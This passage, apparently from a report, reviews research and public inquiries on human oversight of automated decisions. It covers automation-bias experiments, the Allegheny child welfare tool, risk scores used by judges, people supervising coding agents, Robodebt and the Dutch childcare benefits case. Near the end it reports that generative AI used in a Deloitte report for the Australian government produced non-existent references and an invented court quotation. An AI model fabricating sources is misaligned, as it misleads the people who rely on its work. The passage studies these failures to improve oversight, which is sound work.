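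Across all the meals, cognitive forcing made almost no difference to accuracy. The figures imply that when the AI was right, accuracy was about 72% with the explanation alone and 67% with cognitive forcing, a loss that roughly offset the gain when the AI was wrong. The three forms of cognitive forcing did not differ clearly, so the experiment does not show that answering first works better than waiting.

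Participants found the designs with cognitive forcing more complex. The benefit also varied with how much people enjoy mental effort. When the AI was wrong, those who enjoy it got the whole task right 11% of the time with cognitive forcing and 2% without. For everyone else the figures were 6% and 3%, a difference that could be due to chance. Both groups improved at picking the ingredient, the easier part of the task. On harder files, the procedure might mostly help officers who were already inclined to think hard.

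In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) had all 400 online participants answer each question before seeing advice from GPT-4o, then let them change their answers. Each participant attempted two logic questions from a law school admission test and estimated the number of beans in two jars. The researchers showed participants bad advice about as often as good advice.

One group saw the plain advice. For the others, the researchers added a one-sentence reminder to verify it, highlighted the words the model had been least certain about, or left out the final answer so that people had to work it out from the reasoning. The table covers the logic questions where the advice differed from the participant's first answer.

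| | Accepted good advice | Rejected bad advice |
|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 66% | 44% |
| Reminder to verify | 71% | 56% |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 62% |
| Final answer left out | 58% | 63% |

The reminder was the only change that clearly improved appropriate reliance. People who saw it accepted good advice about 1.6 times as often as bad advice, compared with 1.2 times for those given plain advice. The result is encouraging for a single added sentence, but it is fragile because it only just reached statistical significance, the researchers did not adjust for their many comparisons, and the reminder had no such effect on the bean estimates. Bo and colleagues also warn that people may learn to ignore a message that never changes. That could happen to an officer, who could see the reminder forty times a day.

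Like the lesson for Estonian pupils, the other two changes would help an agency only if its system were wrong often enough. If officers deciding whether to pay or hold reacted as these participants did, leaving out the answer would help only if the system were wrong in more than about 30% of the cases where they disagreed with it, and highlighting would help only if it were wrong in more than about 44%. These figures are rough because the drops in how often participants accepted good advice could be due to chance.

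Leaving out the answer had a clearer downside in the bean-jar task, where people then had to do some arithmetic. The share who moved at all towards good advice fell from 91% to 67%. Some probably decided that the advice wasn't worth the effort.

The participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had used the advice well. On the logic questions, their confidence rose more after they wrongly accepted or rejected advice than after they chose correctly. A manager who checked only the files her officers felt unsure about could miss many of their mistakes.

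Professionals also abandon correct answers. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered medical questions with and without help from a language model. The model's help raised their accuracy from 71% to 83%. But when a physician had been right unaided and the model was wrong, she kept the right answer only about 65% of the time. If the benefits officer had to decide before seeing the score, she would have a view of her own, but she might still give it up.

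### Changing the procedure to suit the person

In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) tested intervening only when people trusted an AI system too much or too little. Doctors diagnosed a series of 30 patients and laypeople answered 30 science questions, all with advice from a simulated AI system. After each patient or question, participants learned the right answer and rated their trust in the system.

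When doctors' trust in the system was high, they accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when their trust was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% at other times. A forced pause reduced over-reliance but not under-reliance. Explanations helped more when they were adapted to the user's level of trust. Giving distrustful users reasons to accept the system's advice and trusting users reasons to doubt it cut inappropriate reliance by up to 38%.

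This is hard to copy in an office because the system has to know how much each person trusts it. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to estimate trust from people's behaviour, but their estimates were not accurate enough. An agency could ask its officers how much they trust the system after every file, though an officer might not admit to distrusting a system her manager had just bought.

*What is Human in Judgment?*, which compared people at the US Military Academy with the general public, also concludes that reducing automation bias does not automatically reduce unjustified rejection of AI advice. The academy group was less prone to automation bias, which the paper takes as a sign that training in decision-making and AI can help. But people were not randomly assigned to the academy, so the difference may come from who applies and gets in rather than from training.

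### What people have to answer for

According to *Computer Says No* (2021), people who feel accountable examine decisions more thoroughly and consider more information, which reduces automation bias. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) likewise cites research in which social accountability, the expectation of having to answer to others, reduced the bias. In an experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) tested whether holding people accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions helps.

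Legal accountability mostly determines who is responsible for a harm after it has happened. To change how an officer reads a file, the agency has to tell her beforehand that someone may ask her about it.

What the officer has to answer for also matters. In the earlier example, most of the 585 flagged claims were honest. An officer who answers only for fraudulent payments can protect herself by holding every flagged claim, and one who must justify only her overrides can avoid trouble by agreeing with every flag. Both are responding sensibly to what their manager checks, and neither has any reason to look for the letter from the refuge.

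Making her accountable for accuracy gives her that reason, provided that payments wrongly held count against her as well as payments wrongly made. Overall performance is a vaguer standard. If it includes speed, the manager will find it much easier to count files per day than correct decisions, and the officer will soon notice that her appraisal focuses on speed. To judge her accuracy, the manager needs to investigate a sample of both paid and held claims, which takes staff time.

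### Recruiters and bankers with a biased system

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment on whether professionals would correct a discriminatory system. The researchers, mostly from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each participant saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. Some decided alone, and others received advice from one of two kinds of AI system.

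The applicants were real people. Earlier, 528 members of the public had added up numbers for five minutes, as a stand-in for a job, and decided how much borrowed money to return, as a stand-in for repaying a loan. The researchers used the results to train the AI systems. The "fair" systems ignored gender and nationality, while the "generic" ones used both and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

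Gaudeul and colleagues told participants which kind of system they had, and warned those with a generic one that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. The warning did not reduce their reliance on it. Participants followed the advice in 55% of cases, whether or not the system was biased. Because there were only two applicants to choose from, choosing at random would have matched the advice 50% of the time.

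Even this modest influence changed whom participants picked. Those who decided alone favoured women and Germans. With a fair system, the preference for women disappeared but the preference for Germans remained. With a generic system, participants favoured men and Germans. Human oversight therefore did not prevent the system's bias from affecting the outcome.

Overseers may also accept advice selectively, following it when it matches what they already believe. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) call this "selective adherence" in research on public-sector decisions. The recruiters and bankers in Gaudeul and colleagues' study had stated their preferences beforehand, and those who preferred a type of applicant chose that type more often. The researchers conclude that people overrode the fair AI partly to suit their own preferences. But those preferences had just as much influence on people who had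 no AI, so the advice did not change their effect.

An overall override rate would hide selective acceptance. Suppose a fraud score wrongly flags 100 local and 100 foreign claimants, and an officer clears 80 of the local claimants but only 50 of the foreign ones. Her overall override rate for wrong flags is 65%, which looks fairly good until her manager splits it by nationality. A monthly table of overrides by group could reveal the difference, but more training in how the model works would not.

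How the researchers paid participants may also have influenced the results. Participants earned more if an applicant they had chosen performed well, but nothing extra for treating men and women equally. In follow-up interviews and workshops, thirteen of them put their company's interests ahead of their own view of what was fair. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI and for feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well. An employer could provide both without teaching anyone about machine learning.

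### What a procedure costs and what it leaves to the officer

An officer who handles two hundred recommendations an hour has 18 seconds for each, so a 30-second wait is impossible. At two minutes per file, the wait would take a quarter of her time. Having her decide before she sees the recommendation takes longer, because she has to read the whole file. If that added three minutes to each of forty files a day, it would take two hours, though an agency that objects to the extra time is objecting to having her read the files.

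A manager who adds such a step without reducing the caseload may achieve little. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* cites evidence that time pressure can increase over-reliance, so an officer delayed half a minute by a compulsory pause may skim the letter to catch up. The manager could instead require officers to make their own decision first only on files where a mistake would do the most harm, such as by leaving a family without money for a month.

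If the officer enters her decision before she sees the score, the manager also has a record of how often the score changed her mind and, for files with known answers, can check whether the change was right. DWP's reviewers never see the risk rating, so they leave no such record and can't use the rating to correct their mistakes.

A procedure cannot give people knowledge of the subject. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. Experience made the drop smaller but did not prevent it, so even the experts could have benefited from a better procedure.

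The manager needs some technical knowledge to set up the procedure. Suppose she copies the physicians' nudge and puts the system's accuracy at the top of the screen. If she uses the supplier's figure of 95% correct flags, when only 15% are correct for her own agency's claims, the nudge will encourage officers to trust the flags far too much.

None of these experiments shows whether an AI course still helps once the procedure is good. Qazi and colleagues gave the nudge to physicians who had all been trained, while the BCG experiment varied the training but not how consultants made their decisions. An agency could test both at once by randomly assigning its officers to get a course, a new procedure, both or neither. If the officers with both did no better than those with only the new procedure, the agency could use the course hours for reading files.

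## How professionals oversee AI systems in daily work

Staff in an office rarely know which of an AI system's recommendations are wrong, unlike researchers running an experiment, who plan the errors. A software fault at a child protection office in Pennsylvania gave researchers an unusual chance to see what staff do with wrong scores from a real system.

### Wrong scores at a child abuse hotline

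Staff at Allegheny County's child abuse and neglect hotline decide which calls the county should investigate. Since August 2016 they have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which draws on county records such as earlier calls, criminal cases and behavioural health treatment to estimate each child's risk of removal from home and risk of another call to the hotline. Staff see one number from 1 to 20, the highest for any child in the case. If the removal score is 18 or more, the tool flags the call for mandatory investigation, and staff need a supervisor's approval to close it without an investigation.

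Because of the fault, some database searches returned zero even though the county held records, so some of the scores staff saw were too low or too high, though most were close to correct. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, by De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, later compared the scores staff saw up to December 2017 with recalculated ones.

Staff did not simply follow the tool. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher and about 30% of the rest. Had they gone by the displayed score alone, the two rates would have been equal. They also seem to have chosen well, since more than half of the investigated calls with scores that were too low led the county to offer the family services, compared with 15% of the other investigated calls in that range.

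The evidence on mistaken flags is less reassuring. Staff investigated 66% of all flagged calls but only 57% of those flagged by mistake, which suggests they resisted some of the mistakes. A 2022 analysis by the same researchers, also called *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared the wrongly flagged calls with unflagged ones. Staff investigated the wrongly flagged calls more often, and those investigations seemed less likely to lead to services. Mistaken flags may therefore have influenced staff without fully persuading them, but there were only 41 such calls, too few for a firm conclusion. A flag also made it harder to close a call, so staff may have investigated because they believed the score or just because they wanted to avoid asking a supervisor.

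The fault did not affect calls at random. Calls with scores that were too low may have sounded more alarming on the phone. If so, staff could have handled them correctly without suspecting the score. The recalculated score is also only a prediction, and the researchers could not use investigation results to judge calls that nobody investigated.

The staff made good decisions but did not notice the fault. The researchers suggest that staff might have noticed it if the tool had shown the data behind each score, although staff might also have trusted that display and stopped checking the original records.

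### What the staff knew and the tool did not

For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022), Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues spent about 37 hours observing and interviewing nine of the county's call screeners and four supervisors. By then the county had used the tool for about five years and had changed the model.

Staff overrode the tool mostly because of details in the call. In one case, they thought the score was high mainly because the records included a father who was in jail and had no contact with the child. In another, the score was low, but the caller described a worrying relative visiting the family, and the tool could not account for the visit. Staff also discounted high scores that they blamed on separated parents repeatedly reporting each other.

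They knew far less about the tool itself. Several remembered basic training, years earlier, in how to run it and view the score, but few recalled anyone telling them what data it used. The county deliberately told them little because it worried they would manipulate the inputs to get the score they wanted.

Screeners taught themselves how the tool worked. They bet on what a score would be, and some ran the tool with and without a particular relative to see what changed. Many of their guesses about the model were right, but not all. Several believed that more people in a case meant a higher score. This was true of parents and alleged perpetrators, but more children lowered the score. A screener who didn't know this might dismiss a large family's high score as inflated when the children had, if anything, lowered it.

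This is a good argument for some technical training. Training could have stopped the staff from discounting scores for the wrong reasons, although they did not need it to realise that a jailed father was no danger at home. Several said they would use the tool better if they understood it.

Staff sometimes disagreed with the tool because they mostly asked whether a child was safe now, while it predicted what would happen over the next two years. A screener could accept that a high score was accurate and still decide that a teenager who was skipping school did not need an investigation.

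Staff were also under pressure to agree with the tool's scores. An analytics team discussed overrides of mandatory flags at monthly meetings, and several people thought there was an unspoken limit on how many were allowed. Some admitted they sometimes followed the score against their own judgement. Staff had to explain each override on a form, and those who used it to criticise the tool often got no reply or a defence of the score.

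#### Racial disparities

In GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), a summary of their own study, Cheng and co-authors credit child welfare workers with reducing an algorithmic tool's racial disparities, whether or not they meant to. One worker dismissed a ten-year-old prison record as irrelevant to the family's current situation. The 2022 edition of *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* has figures for the first 17 months.

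| Share of calls investigated | Involving Black children | Other calls | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool | 68% | 59% | 9 |
| Staff with the tool | 62% | 53% | 9 |
| Tool alone, simulated | 66% | 51% | 15 |

The staff kept the tool from widening the gap but did not narrow the existing one. A smaller gap also does not prove that the decisions were better, because the figures don't show which children were in danger.

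### Judges who depart from risk scores

Judges have also used risk scores, with less encouraging results. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) examines American judges who received predictions of reoffending when sentencing people for felonies. Higher scores led judges to give longer sentences, and lower scores led them to give shorter ones.

But the judges also departed systematically from the recommendations. Stevenson and Doleac (2024) suggest that the judges were pursuing aims other than reducing risk. The scores did not detectably improve public safety or reduce imprisonment.

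A judge can have a good reason to depart from a risk score, because sentencing also depends on how serious the crime was and what punishment is fair, and a prediction of reoffending cannot determine either. But judges can also depart from a score out of prejudice. Albright's *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019, cited in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*), a study of bail decisions in Kentucky, found that judges overrode low and moderate risk scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones. Judges in whiter counties also followed the recommendations more often. Both patterns widened the racial gap in detention.

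Two defendants with the same low score could receive different decisions because a human had intervened. In Allegheny County, by contrast, researchers found no sign that staff followed the tool more readily for one race than another. Letting staff override a system can reduce its bias in one office and increase it in another.

Albright also used a natural experiment in Kentucky, where some bail cases came with a recommendation and others did not. Recommending leniency increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases. She suggests that the recommendation may have made mistakes less damaging for the judges. A judge who releases someone who then commits a crime can point out that the system recommended it. The recommendation may therefore have shielded judges from blame, whereas Elish's human operators took the blame for a machine.

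Judges can also be more sceptical of errors in one direction than in the other. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* describes research on sentencing recommendations in Maryland that people had miscalculated. Judges tended to follow recommendations that were too lenient for violent offences but discounted those that were too harsh.

### What a low override rate can mean

Allegheny staff declined to investigate about a third of flagged calls in the first 17 months. Other public bodies have reported far fewer overrides. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used a scoring system to sort unemployed people into three groups that determined what help they could get. Staff could change the group but did so in fewer than 1 in 100 cases, according to figures publicised by Panoptykon, a Polish digital rights organisation. In Catalonia, prison staff use a tool called RisCanvi to assess the risk that prisoners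 will reoffend. The newspaper *La Vanguardia* reported in 2021 that staff departed from its result about 3% of the time.

Such override rates cannot prove on their own that staff are rubber-stamping decisions, though the critics who treat them as evidence of this may be right. In each of the following imaginary offices, staff override 30 out of 1,000 recommendations.

| | System wrong on | Correct overrides | Mistaken overrides | Errors missed |
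|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate system, careful staff | 35 | 28 | 2 | 7 |
| Poor system, deferential staff | 200 | 24 | 6 | 176 |
| Accurate system, poor overrides | 35 | 3 | 27 | 32 |

The first office does almost everything right. The second lets through most of a bad system's errors, although most of its overrides are correct. In the third, staff mostly intervene when they shouldn't.

Records can also show agreement where there was none. An Allegheny screener who follows a score against her own judgement appears to agree with it. A worker who plays down an allegation when entering it, to keep the score from rising unfairly, also appears to agree. One worker described avoiding overstated allegation types for this reason.

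Staff sometimes have more than two options. *Better Together?* (2025) describes a field experiment at an American child welfare agency, where workers could open an investigation on a low-risk or high-risk track, offer preventive help, or refer the family to other services. A worker who doesn't investigate a family with a high risk score may still have arranged help for it.

The trial randomised whether workers had the algorithm's score. Workers with the score investigated families with high predicted risk less often, and families with low predicted risk more often, than workers without it. Yet the tool seemed to help workers target visits better and to reduce racial disparities. An auditor who measured only how closely decisions followed the score would have judged the trial a failure.

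A manager whose officers override the system on 3% of files could start by asking experienced colleagues to decide a random sample of those files without seeing the score. If the colleagues disagree with the system on 4% of them, her officers' 3% looks unremarkable. If they disagree on 20%, the score is probably changing many of her officers' decisions, and she needs to find out whether the colleagues or the system is right.

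She needs outcomes for that, including outcomes from some cases where staff followed a recommendation to do nothing. Logs of which documents officers opened, and for how long, would help her find approvals that nobody could have thought about. A fault like Allegheny's is also useful, because it shows what staff do when the advice is wrong and they don't know that anyone will check. Few agencies would want to publicise such a fault, though, and the researchers praise the county for its openness.

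### People who supervise AI agents

An overseer reviewing a risk score has one number to consider, but an AI agent carries out a task in many steps, such as writing a program, running it and correcting the errors. The person supervising the agent may have to approve steps along the way or judge the finished work.

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, interviewed eight students and four working professionals who regularly used generative AI. Participants checked its output more carefully when the stakes were high, and less carefully when they were in a hurry or as the system kept succeeding. One participant explained that once she knew it was doing a good job, she let it continue.

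Checking less is sometimes sensible, because checking every low-stakes answer would waste time. But some interviewees realised only afterwards that they had stopped paying attention. One started checking again after an AI system cited an article that didn't exist. Others kept sending instructions without thinking about the system's work, so a log of their activity would not prove that they had overseen it.

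The researchers then tested 36 people who knew at least basic Python. A coding agent wrote short programs for them, and they could inspect, test and change the code. In two of the six tasks, the code contained a defect that the automatic checks did not catch. The instructions had warned participants that those checks covered only basic functions. Because this was a laboratory study, it shows what people can miss but not how often they miss it at work.

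Participants fixed 28 of 71 hidden defects, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed the defect, they still rated their confidence that the program met every requirement at four or five out of five. They spent almost eleven minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and under six on tasks where they missed it, though finding a defect also gives people more to do.

Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. The exact percentages are uncertain because there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, but the results suggest that knowing how to judge the work matters more than being familiar with the tool.

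An obvious failure made people more alert, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed a hidden defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came immediately after a task in which the checks had failed, but in only 1 of 11 cases when one successful task came in between. These numbers are very small, and the tasks differed in difficulty.

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that repeated approval requests wear people down until they stop reading them, and that people who delegate their work gradually lose the skills they need to check it. Even experienced developers take shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will do what its plan describes. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi want employers to rotate overseers, teach them to recognise fatigue and keep them practising the underlying work.

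Mitchell and colleagues base this argument on earlier research and do not test their remedies. The concern about skills is plausible, and one of Dissanayake's interviewees said her own coding was getting rusty. As a simple precaution, an agency could have officers decide some claims from start to finish without the agent. That would keep them in practice and provide decisions to compare with the agent's.

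### What went with good overrides

The Allegheny researchers could not vary the staff's working conditions, so they can only suggest which ones helped. The most likely is access to other information. When the tool wrongly read a family's history as zero, staff could still hear the caller and look up the correct records. If the county had replaced the records with the score, staff would have had little reason to doubt the score.

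Many staff had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, so they could interpret the records themselves. New employees may not learn this. When Kawakami and colleagues did their interviews, four of the nine screeners had never done the job without the tool. The good results from 2016 and 2017 might not last as the older staff retire, unless the county teaches their replacements to assess a family without a score.

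Time also seems to have helped. While researchers watched, two supervisors made 14 decisions in an hour and a half, or about one every six and a half minutes, after screeners had gathered the information. The benefits officer has less than a third of that time if she gets two minutes per file. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) argues that pressures like these strongly influence how workers make decisions with algorithms, and that most experiments leave them out.

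Staff had only partial authority to reject the tool's advice, because they needed approval to reject a flag. The clearest hint that they followed advice they should have rejected comes from flags that were mistaken.

The evidence that feedback helps comes more from the coding study. Participants fixed 28% of hidden defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing how their earlier programs had performed. Because everyone saw their results, practice could explain some or all of the improvement. In Allegheny County, staff who commented on the tool rarely got a useful answer, so they may have overridden it well despite the feedback they received.

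Kawakami and colleagues recorded no AI training beyond the brief instruction in running the tool. Dissanayake and colleagues recorded experience with AI agents but not courses in using them. Neither study compared trained with untrained staff, so neither shows whether a good AI course would have improved their overrides. The Allegheny staff do show that people with very little technical training can correct many of a system's errors if they know the work and can see what the system missed.

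## What public inquiries found when automated decisions failed

Allegheny County's staff could correct a wrong score because they still handled every call. When Australia's Department of Human Services (DHS) set out in 2015 to recover supposed overpayments of benefits, it took most of its staff out of the process. The scheme, which became known as Robodebt, ran for more than four years and raised debts using a calculation that could not show whether anyone owed money.

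A royal commission, Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry, reported on the scheme in July 2023. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reproduces long extracts from the report's overview.

### A debt made by division

Robodebt used no machine learning. Under Australian law, a person's benefit depends on what she earned in each fortnight. The tax office told DHS how much an employer had paid her and over what period, often a whole financial year. DHS's computer divided the total evenly among the fortnights in that period and compared the result with what she had declared.

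Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 from July to December, the first half of Australia's financial year. She then loses her job, claims benefits for the second half and truthfully declares no income.

| | Real income per fortnight | Income after averaging |
|---|---|---|
| July to December, in work (13 fortnights) | A$2,000 | A$1,000 |
| January to June, on benefits (13 fortnights) | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Whole year | A$26,000 | A$26,000 |

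The computer attributes A$1,000 of undeclared income to every fortnight she was on benefits. Suppose her benefit was A$500 a fortnight and fell by 50 cents for each dollar of income above A$100. On the averaged figures she was entitled to only A$50, so she appears to owe A$450 for each of 13 fortnights, or A$5,850. The scheme's 10% penalty brings the bill to A$6,435, although she owes nothing.

Averaging works for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight of the period. It would also have worked here if the employer had given exact dates, but employers only had to state the financial year. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the commission, explained in Austaxpolicy that many people on benefits don't have steady earnings. Students are especially unlikely to have them, because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

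### How DHS removed the human checks

DHS had compared its records with the tax office's for years. It used to pick about 20,000 files a year with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. A compliance officer then read each file, contacted the person and, if that didn't settle the matter, asked the employer for details. Officers rarely used averaging, and when they did, they often had the person's agreement.

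Robodebt began with 866,857 discrepancies from three financial years, or about 289,000 a year, more than 14 times the previous annual number. The planned savings depended on handling most of them online without staff. People had to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips from five years earlier, although the Department of Human Services (DHS) had told them on its website to keep payslips for only six months. DHS left its compliance team's phone number out of the letters so that people would respond online.

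The extra files were also weaker evidence of overpayment. Officers had already reviewed the 20,000 most suspicious files for each year, and the commission thought those had probably yielded most of the money. DHS seems to have assumed that hundreds of thousands of discrepancies meant hundreds of thousands of debts. A manager who had worked out how many flagged claimants were honest would have had reason to doubt that assumption.

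Keeping staff in the process would not have been enough. In 2015 DHS staff handled cases in a manual version of the scheme, but the department still relied on the tax office's figures to raise a debt when someone didn't reply. According to a whistleblower's account in Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, DHS did not allow officers to check the computer's results against evidence that people or their employers had already provided, so even an officer who knew the law could not apply it or use a payslip she already had.

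### Who knew, and who could have stopped it

DHS ran the scheme, but the Department of Social Services (DSS) was responsible for social security policy. DSS lawyers spotted the legal problem before the scheme began. The table is based on *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*.

| When | What people learned | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | DSS's lawyers warned that averaging might not be consistent with the law, and its policy staff warned that the debts might be wrong | DHS told ministers in February 2015 that the proposal would need new legislation |
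| March 2015 | Cabinet's budget committee received a proposal that did not mention averaging and stated that no legislation was needed | The committee approved it |
| 2015 | Pilots showed that only about 40% of people made contact | DHS expanded the scheme without a proper evaluation |
| Early 2017 | The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, asked whether the scheme was lawful | DSS provided a new opinion in favour of averaging and a false explanation of the old one |
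| August 2018 | A law firm's draft advice to DSS stated that averaging was not permissible | DSS never had the draft finalised or acted on it |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, gave similar advice | The government stopped raising debts on averaging alone in November |

The most useful warning for a manager came from the pilots. Self Employed Australia quotes the commission's conclusion that, at full scale, 60% of the planned reviews could be expected to produce debts that were probably inaccurate. That would have been about 520,000 debts. By late January 2017, DHS had raised averaged debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had been through the online system. The two measures senior managers were tracking, completed reviews and savings, both looked excellent.

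Several members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which heard appeals against the debts, also found the fault and ruled that averaging could not prove a debt on its own. DHS corrected those cases but kept averaging other people's income. The tribunal didn't publish its first-level decisions, so few outsiders could see the pattern. The benefits officer has a similar problem when she pays one refuge resident but can't change how the agency treats the next.

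The Ombudsman had the power to investigate but depended on the departments for information. DSS eventually gave him the 2014 advice and said DHS had since changed the proposal to let people correct their income figures, but the proposal had always included this. He might have discovered that if he had asked for the instructions DSS originally gave its lawyers. In April 2017 he reported that the scheme's rules reflected the law, and ministers then cited his report against their critics.

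#### Ignorance or dishonesty

The Royal Commission referred six people to Australia's anti-corruption body. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that two of them had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One, a general manager at DHS, intentionally misled DSS officers by telling them the scheme would not involve averaging. The other, a senior official at DSS, intentionally misled the Ombudsman. The investigators cleared the other four, including Scott Morrison, who was the responsible minister in 2015 and later prime minister. They referred no one for prosecution because they lacked enough admissible evidence to prove an offence.

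The two commissions disagreed about how much people knew. The Royal Commission did not believe that anyone closely involved could have thought the proposal no longer included averaging. The National Anti-Corruption Commission agreed there had been serious maladministration but found dishonesty in fewer people. It blamed the DHS manager's conduct partly on a rushed timetable, unreasonable pressure from above and his branch's "profound ignorance of social security law". The branch had also failed to involve DHS's lawyers properly.

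The disagreement matters for training. A short course could have taught the branch that benefits depend on fortnightly income, and a manager who knew that might have called a lawyer. But the DHS manager knew that averaging was central to the scheme when he told DSS otherwise, and no course on social security or algorithms would have prevented that.

The investigation's findings about Cabinet are the most useful part for board members. The scheme was one of 51 social services proposals in that year's budget. The committee met for four to six hours at a time over several weeks, and ministers worked from short summaries, usually giving little attention to the attached proposals. Investigators accepted that ministers had to rely on their departments. They concluded that an independent legal opinion would very probably have prevented approval without new legislation, and that officials should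 have to attach one to any similar proposal, which would let even a busy minister notice if it was missing.

### The Dutch childcare benefits case

The Dutch tax office pays parents an allowance towards the cost of childcare. About 583,000 households received it, according to an investigation report by the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens. Between 2004 and 2019, the office wrongly treated thousands of families as fraudsters, stopped their payments and demanded money back. A parliamentary committee called this an "unprecedented injustice", and the government resigned in January 2021 (Dutch News, *Tax office fined €2.7m for discriminating against dual national families*, 2021).

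This case involved machine learning, unlike Robodebt. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes a self-learning model that scored applications by their risk of being inaccurate. The applications with the highest scores went to an official for manual review. One input was whether the applicant was a Dutch national.

The Dutch officials knew that an application was supposed to be risky but were not told why its score was high, which gave them a suspicion but no reason they could check against the file. DWP's reviewers don't see the reasons either, but they also don't know which files the model picked. More training could have taught the Dutch officials to read the file carefully, but they still could not have discovered that nationality had raised the score.

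Some of the information behind the scores was also poor. The tax office kept a secret blacklist of suspected fraudsters that mixed credible tips with unsubstantiated ones. Being on it raised a parent's risk score, so a rumour could increase the score an official received.

#### The use of nationality

The data protection authority found that the tax office had broken the law by using nationality to assess applications, fight fraud and determine risk. Its statement, *Methods used by Dutch Tax Administration unlawful and discriminatory*, explains that the right to the allowance depends on living lawfully in the Netherlands, regardless of nationality. A manager who knew that rule could have questioned the use of nationality without understanding how the model learned.

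The office should also have deleted the second nationalities of Dutch citizens from its system in 2014, but it still had them for 1.4 million people in May 2018, according to NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020).

Deleting nationality from a model doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Amnesty International points out that an apparently neutral feature such as a postcode can act as a proxy for nationality or ethnicity. Someone has to compare error rates by group to find out whether it does. This is the strongest argument for technical training from either scandal, because a lawyer who checked only the list of inputs could miss a proxy.

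#### Early warnings

People outside the tax office noticed signs of discrimination years before the official finding. At the end of 2016, staff at a childminder agency in Eindhoven saw that a tax official had a spreadsheet listing parents' second nationalities. At a daycare centre in Almere, half of the parents had lost their allowance a few years earlier. In 2017, the data protection authority asked the tax office whether it registered second nationalities and used them to select people for checks. The office denied it, NL Times reported.

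The office also received an internal warning in March 2017, when one of its lawyers advised in a memo that it had wronged a group of parents and should compensate them. Managers did not follow the advice. As in Australia, someone with the right knowledge had used it but lacked the power to do more.

The model caused only part of the harm. Teams of officials also investigated whole groups of parents who used the same childcare provider. For years, the tax office applied the law so strictly that a parent who couldn't prove she had paid a few hundred euros of her own share might have to return a whole year's allowance, perhaps €10,000. The administrative courts accepted this interpretation until 2019. A model that treated every nationality equally would still have selected some parents for this treatment. The committee criticised parliament and the courts as well as the tax office.

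### A report with invented sources

Professionals can also pass on false output from generative AI in work that doesn't involve deciding individual cases. In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consultancy Deloitte to review the computer system that automatically penalises jobseekers who break benefit rules. Deloitte's report came out in July 2025 and cost about A$440,000.

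In August 2025, an academic told a journalist that some of the works cited in a Deloitte report for the Australian government did not seem to exist. The report's first version included three non-existent academic references and an invented quotation from a Federal Court judgment (Tadros and Karp, 2025, *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report*). Deloitte admitted using generative AI and agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee, according to *Deloitte to repay Australian govt over flawed $440,000 report aided by AI* (Storyboard18, 2025). The admission doesn't prove that AI produced every error, but language models are known to invent plausible references.

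Basic checks would have caught these errors. A junior employee could have looked up each reference in a library catalogue and searched the judgment for the quoted words. Checking 150 references at three minutes each would take seven and a half hours. The department could also have checked just a sample. If 15 of the 150 were false, an official who looked up 20 at random would have had about a 90% chance of finding at least one false reference.

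National AI courses also address this failure directly, since they teach people to check facts against trusted sources. But the firm is unlikely to have failed through ignorance of the technology, as it had announced a US$3 billion investment in generative AI (Paoli, 2025, *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report*). More probably, nobody was assigned to open the sources, or the person assigned ran out of time.

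Checking that the references were real would not have shown whether the report's conclusions were sound. A real court judgment can fail to support the sentence that cites it, and only someone who knows the law is likely to notice. The academic who raised concerns worked on welfare, so he was well placed to doubt a book on the subject he had never heard of.

### What kind of failures these were

Most of the failures fit more than one category, so the table gives the main one first.

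| Failure | Kind | Who could have stopped it | What was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt: treating yearly income as fortnightly income | Legal, technical | DHS managers | Knowledge of benefits law, and a call to a lawyer |
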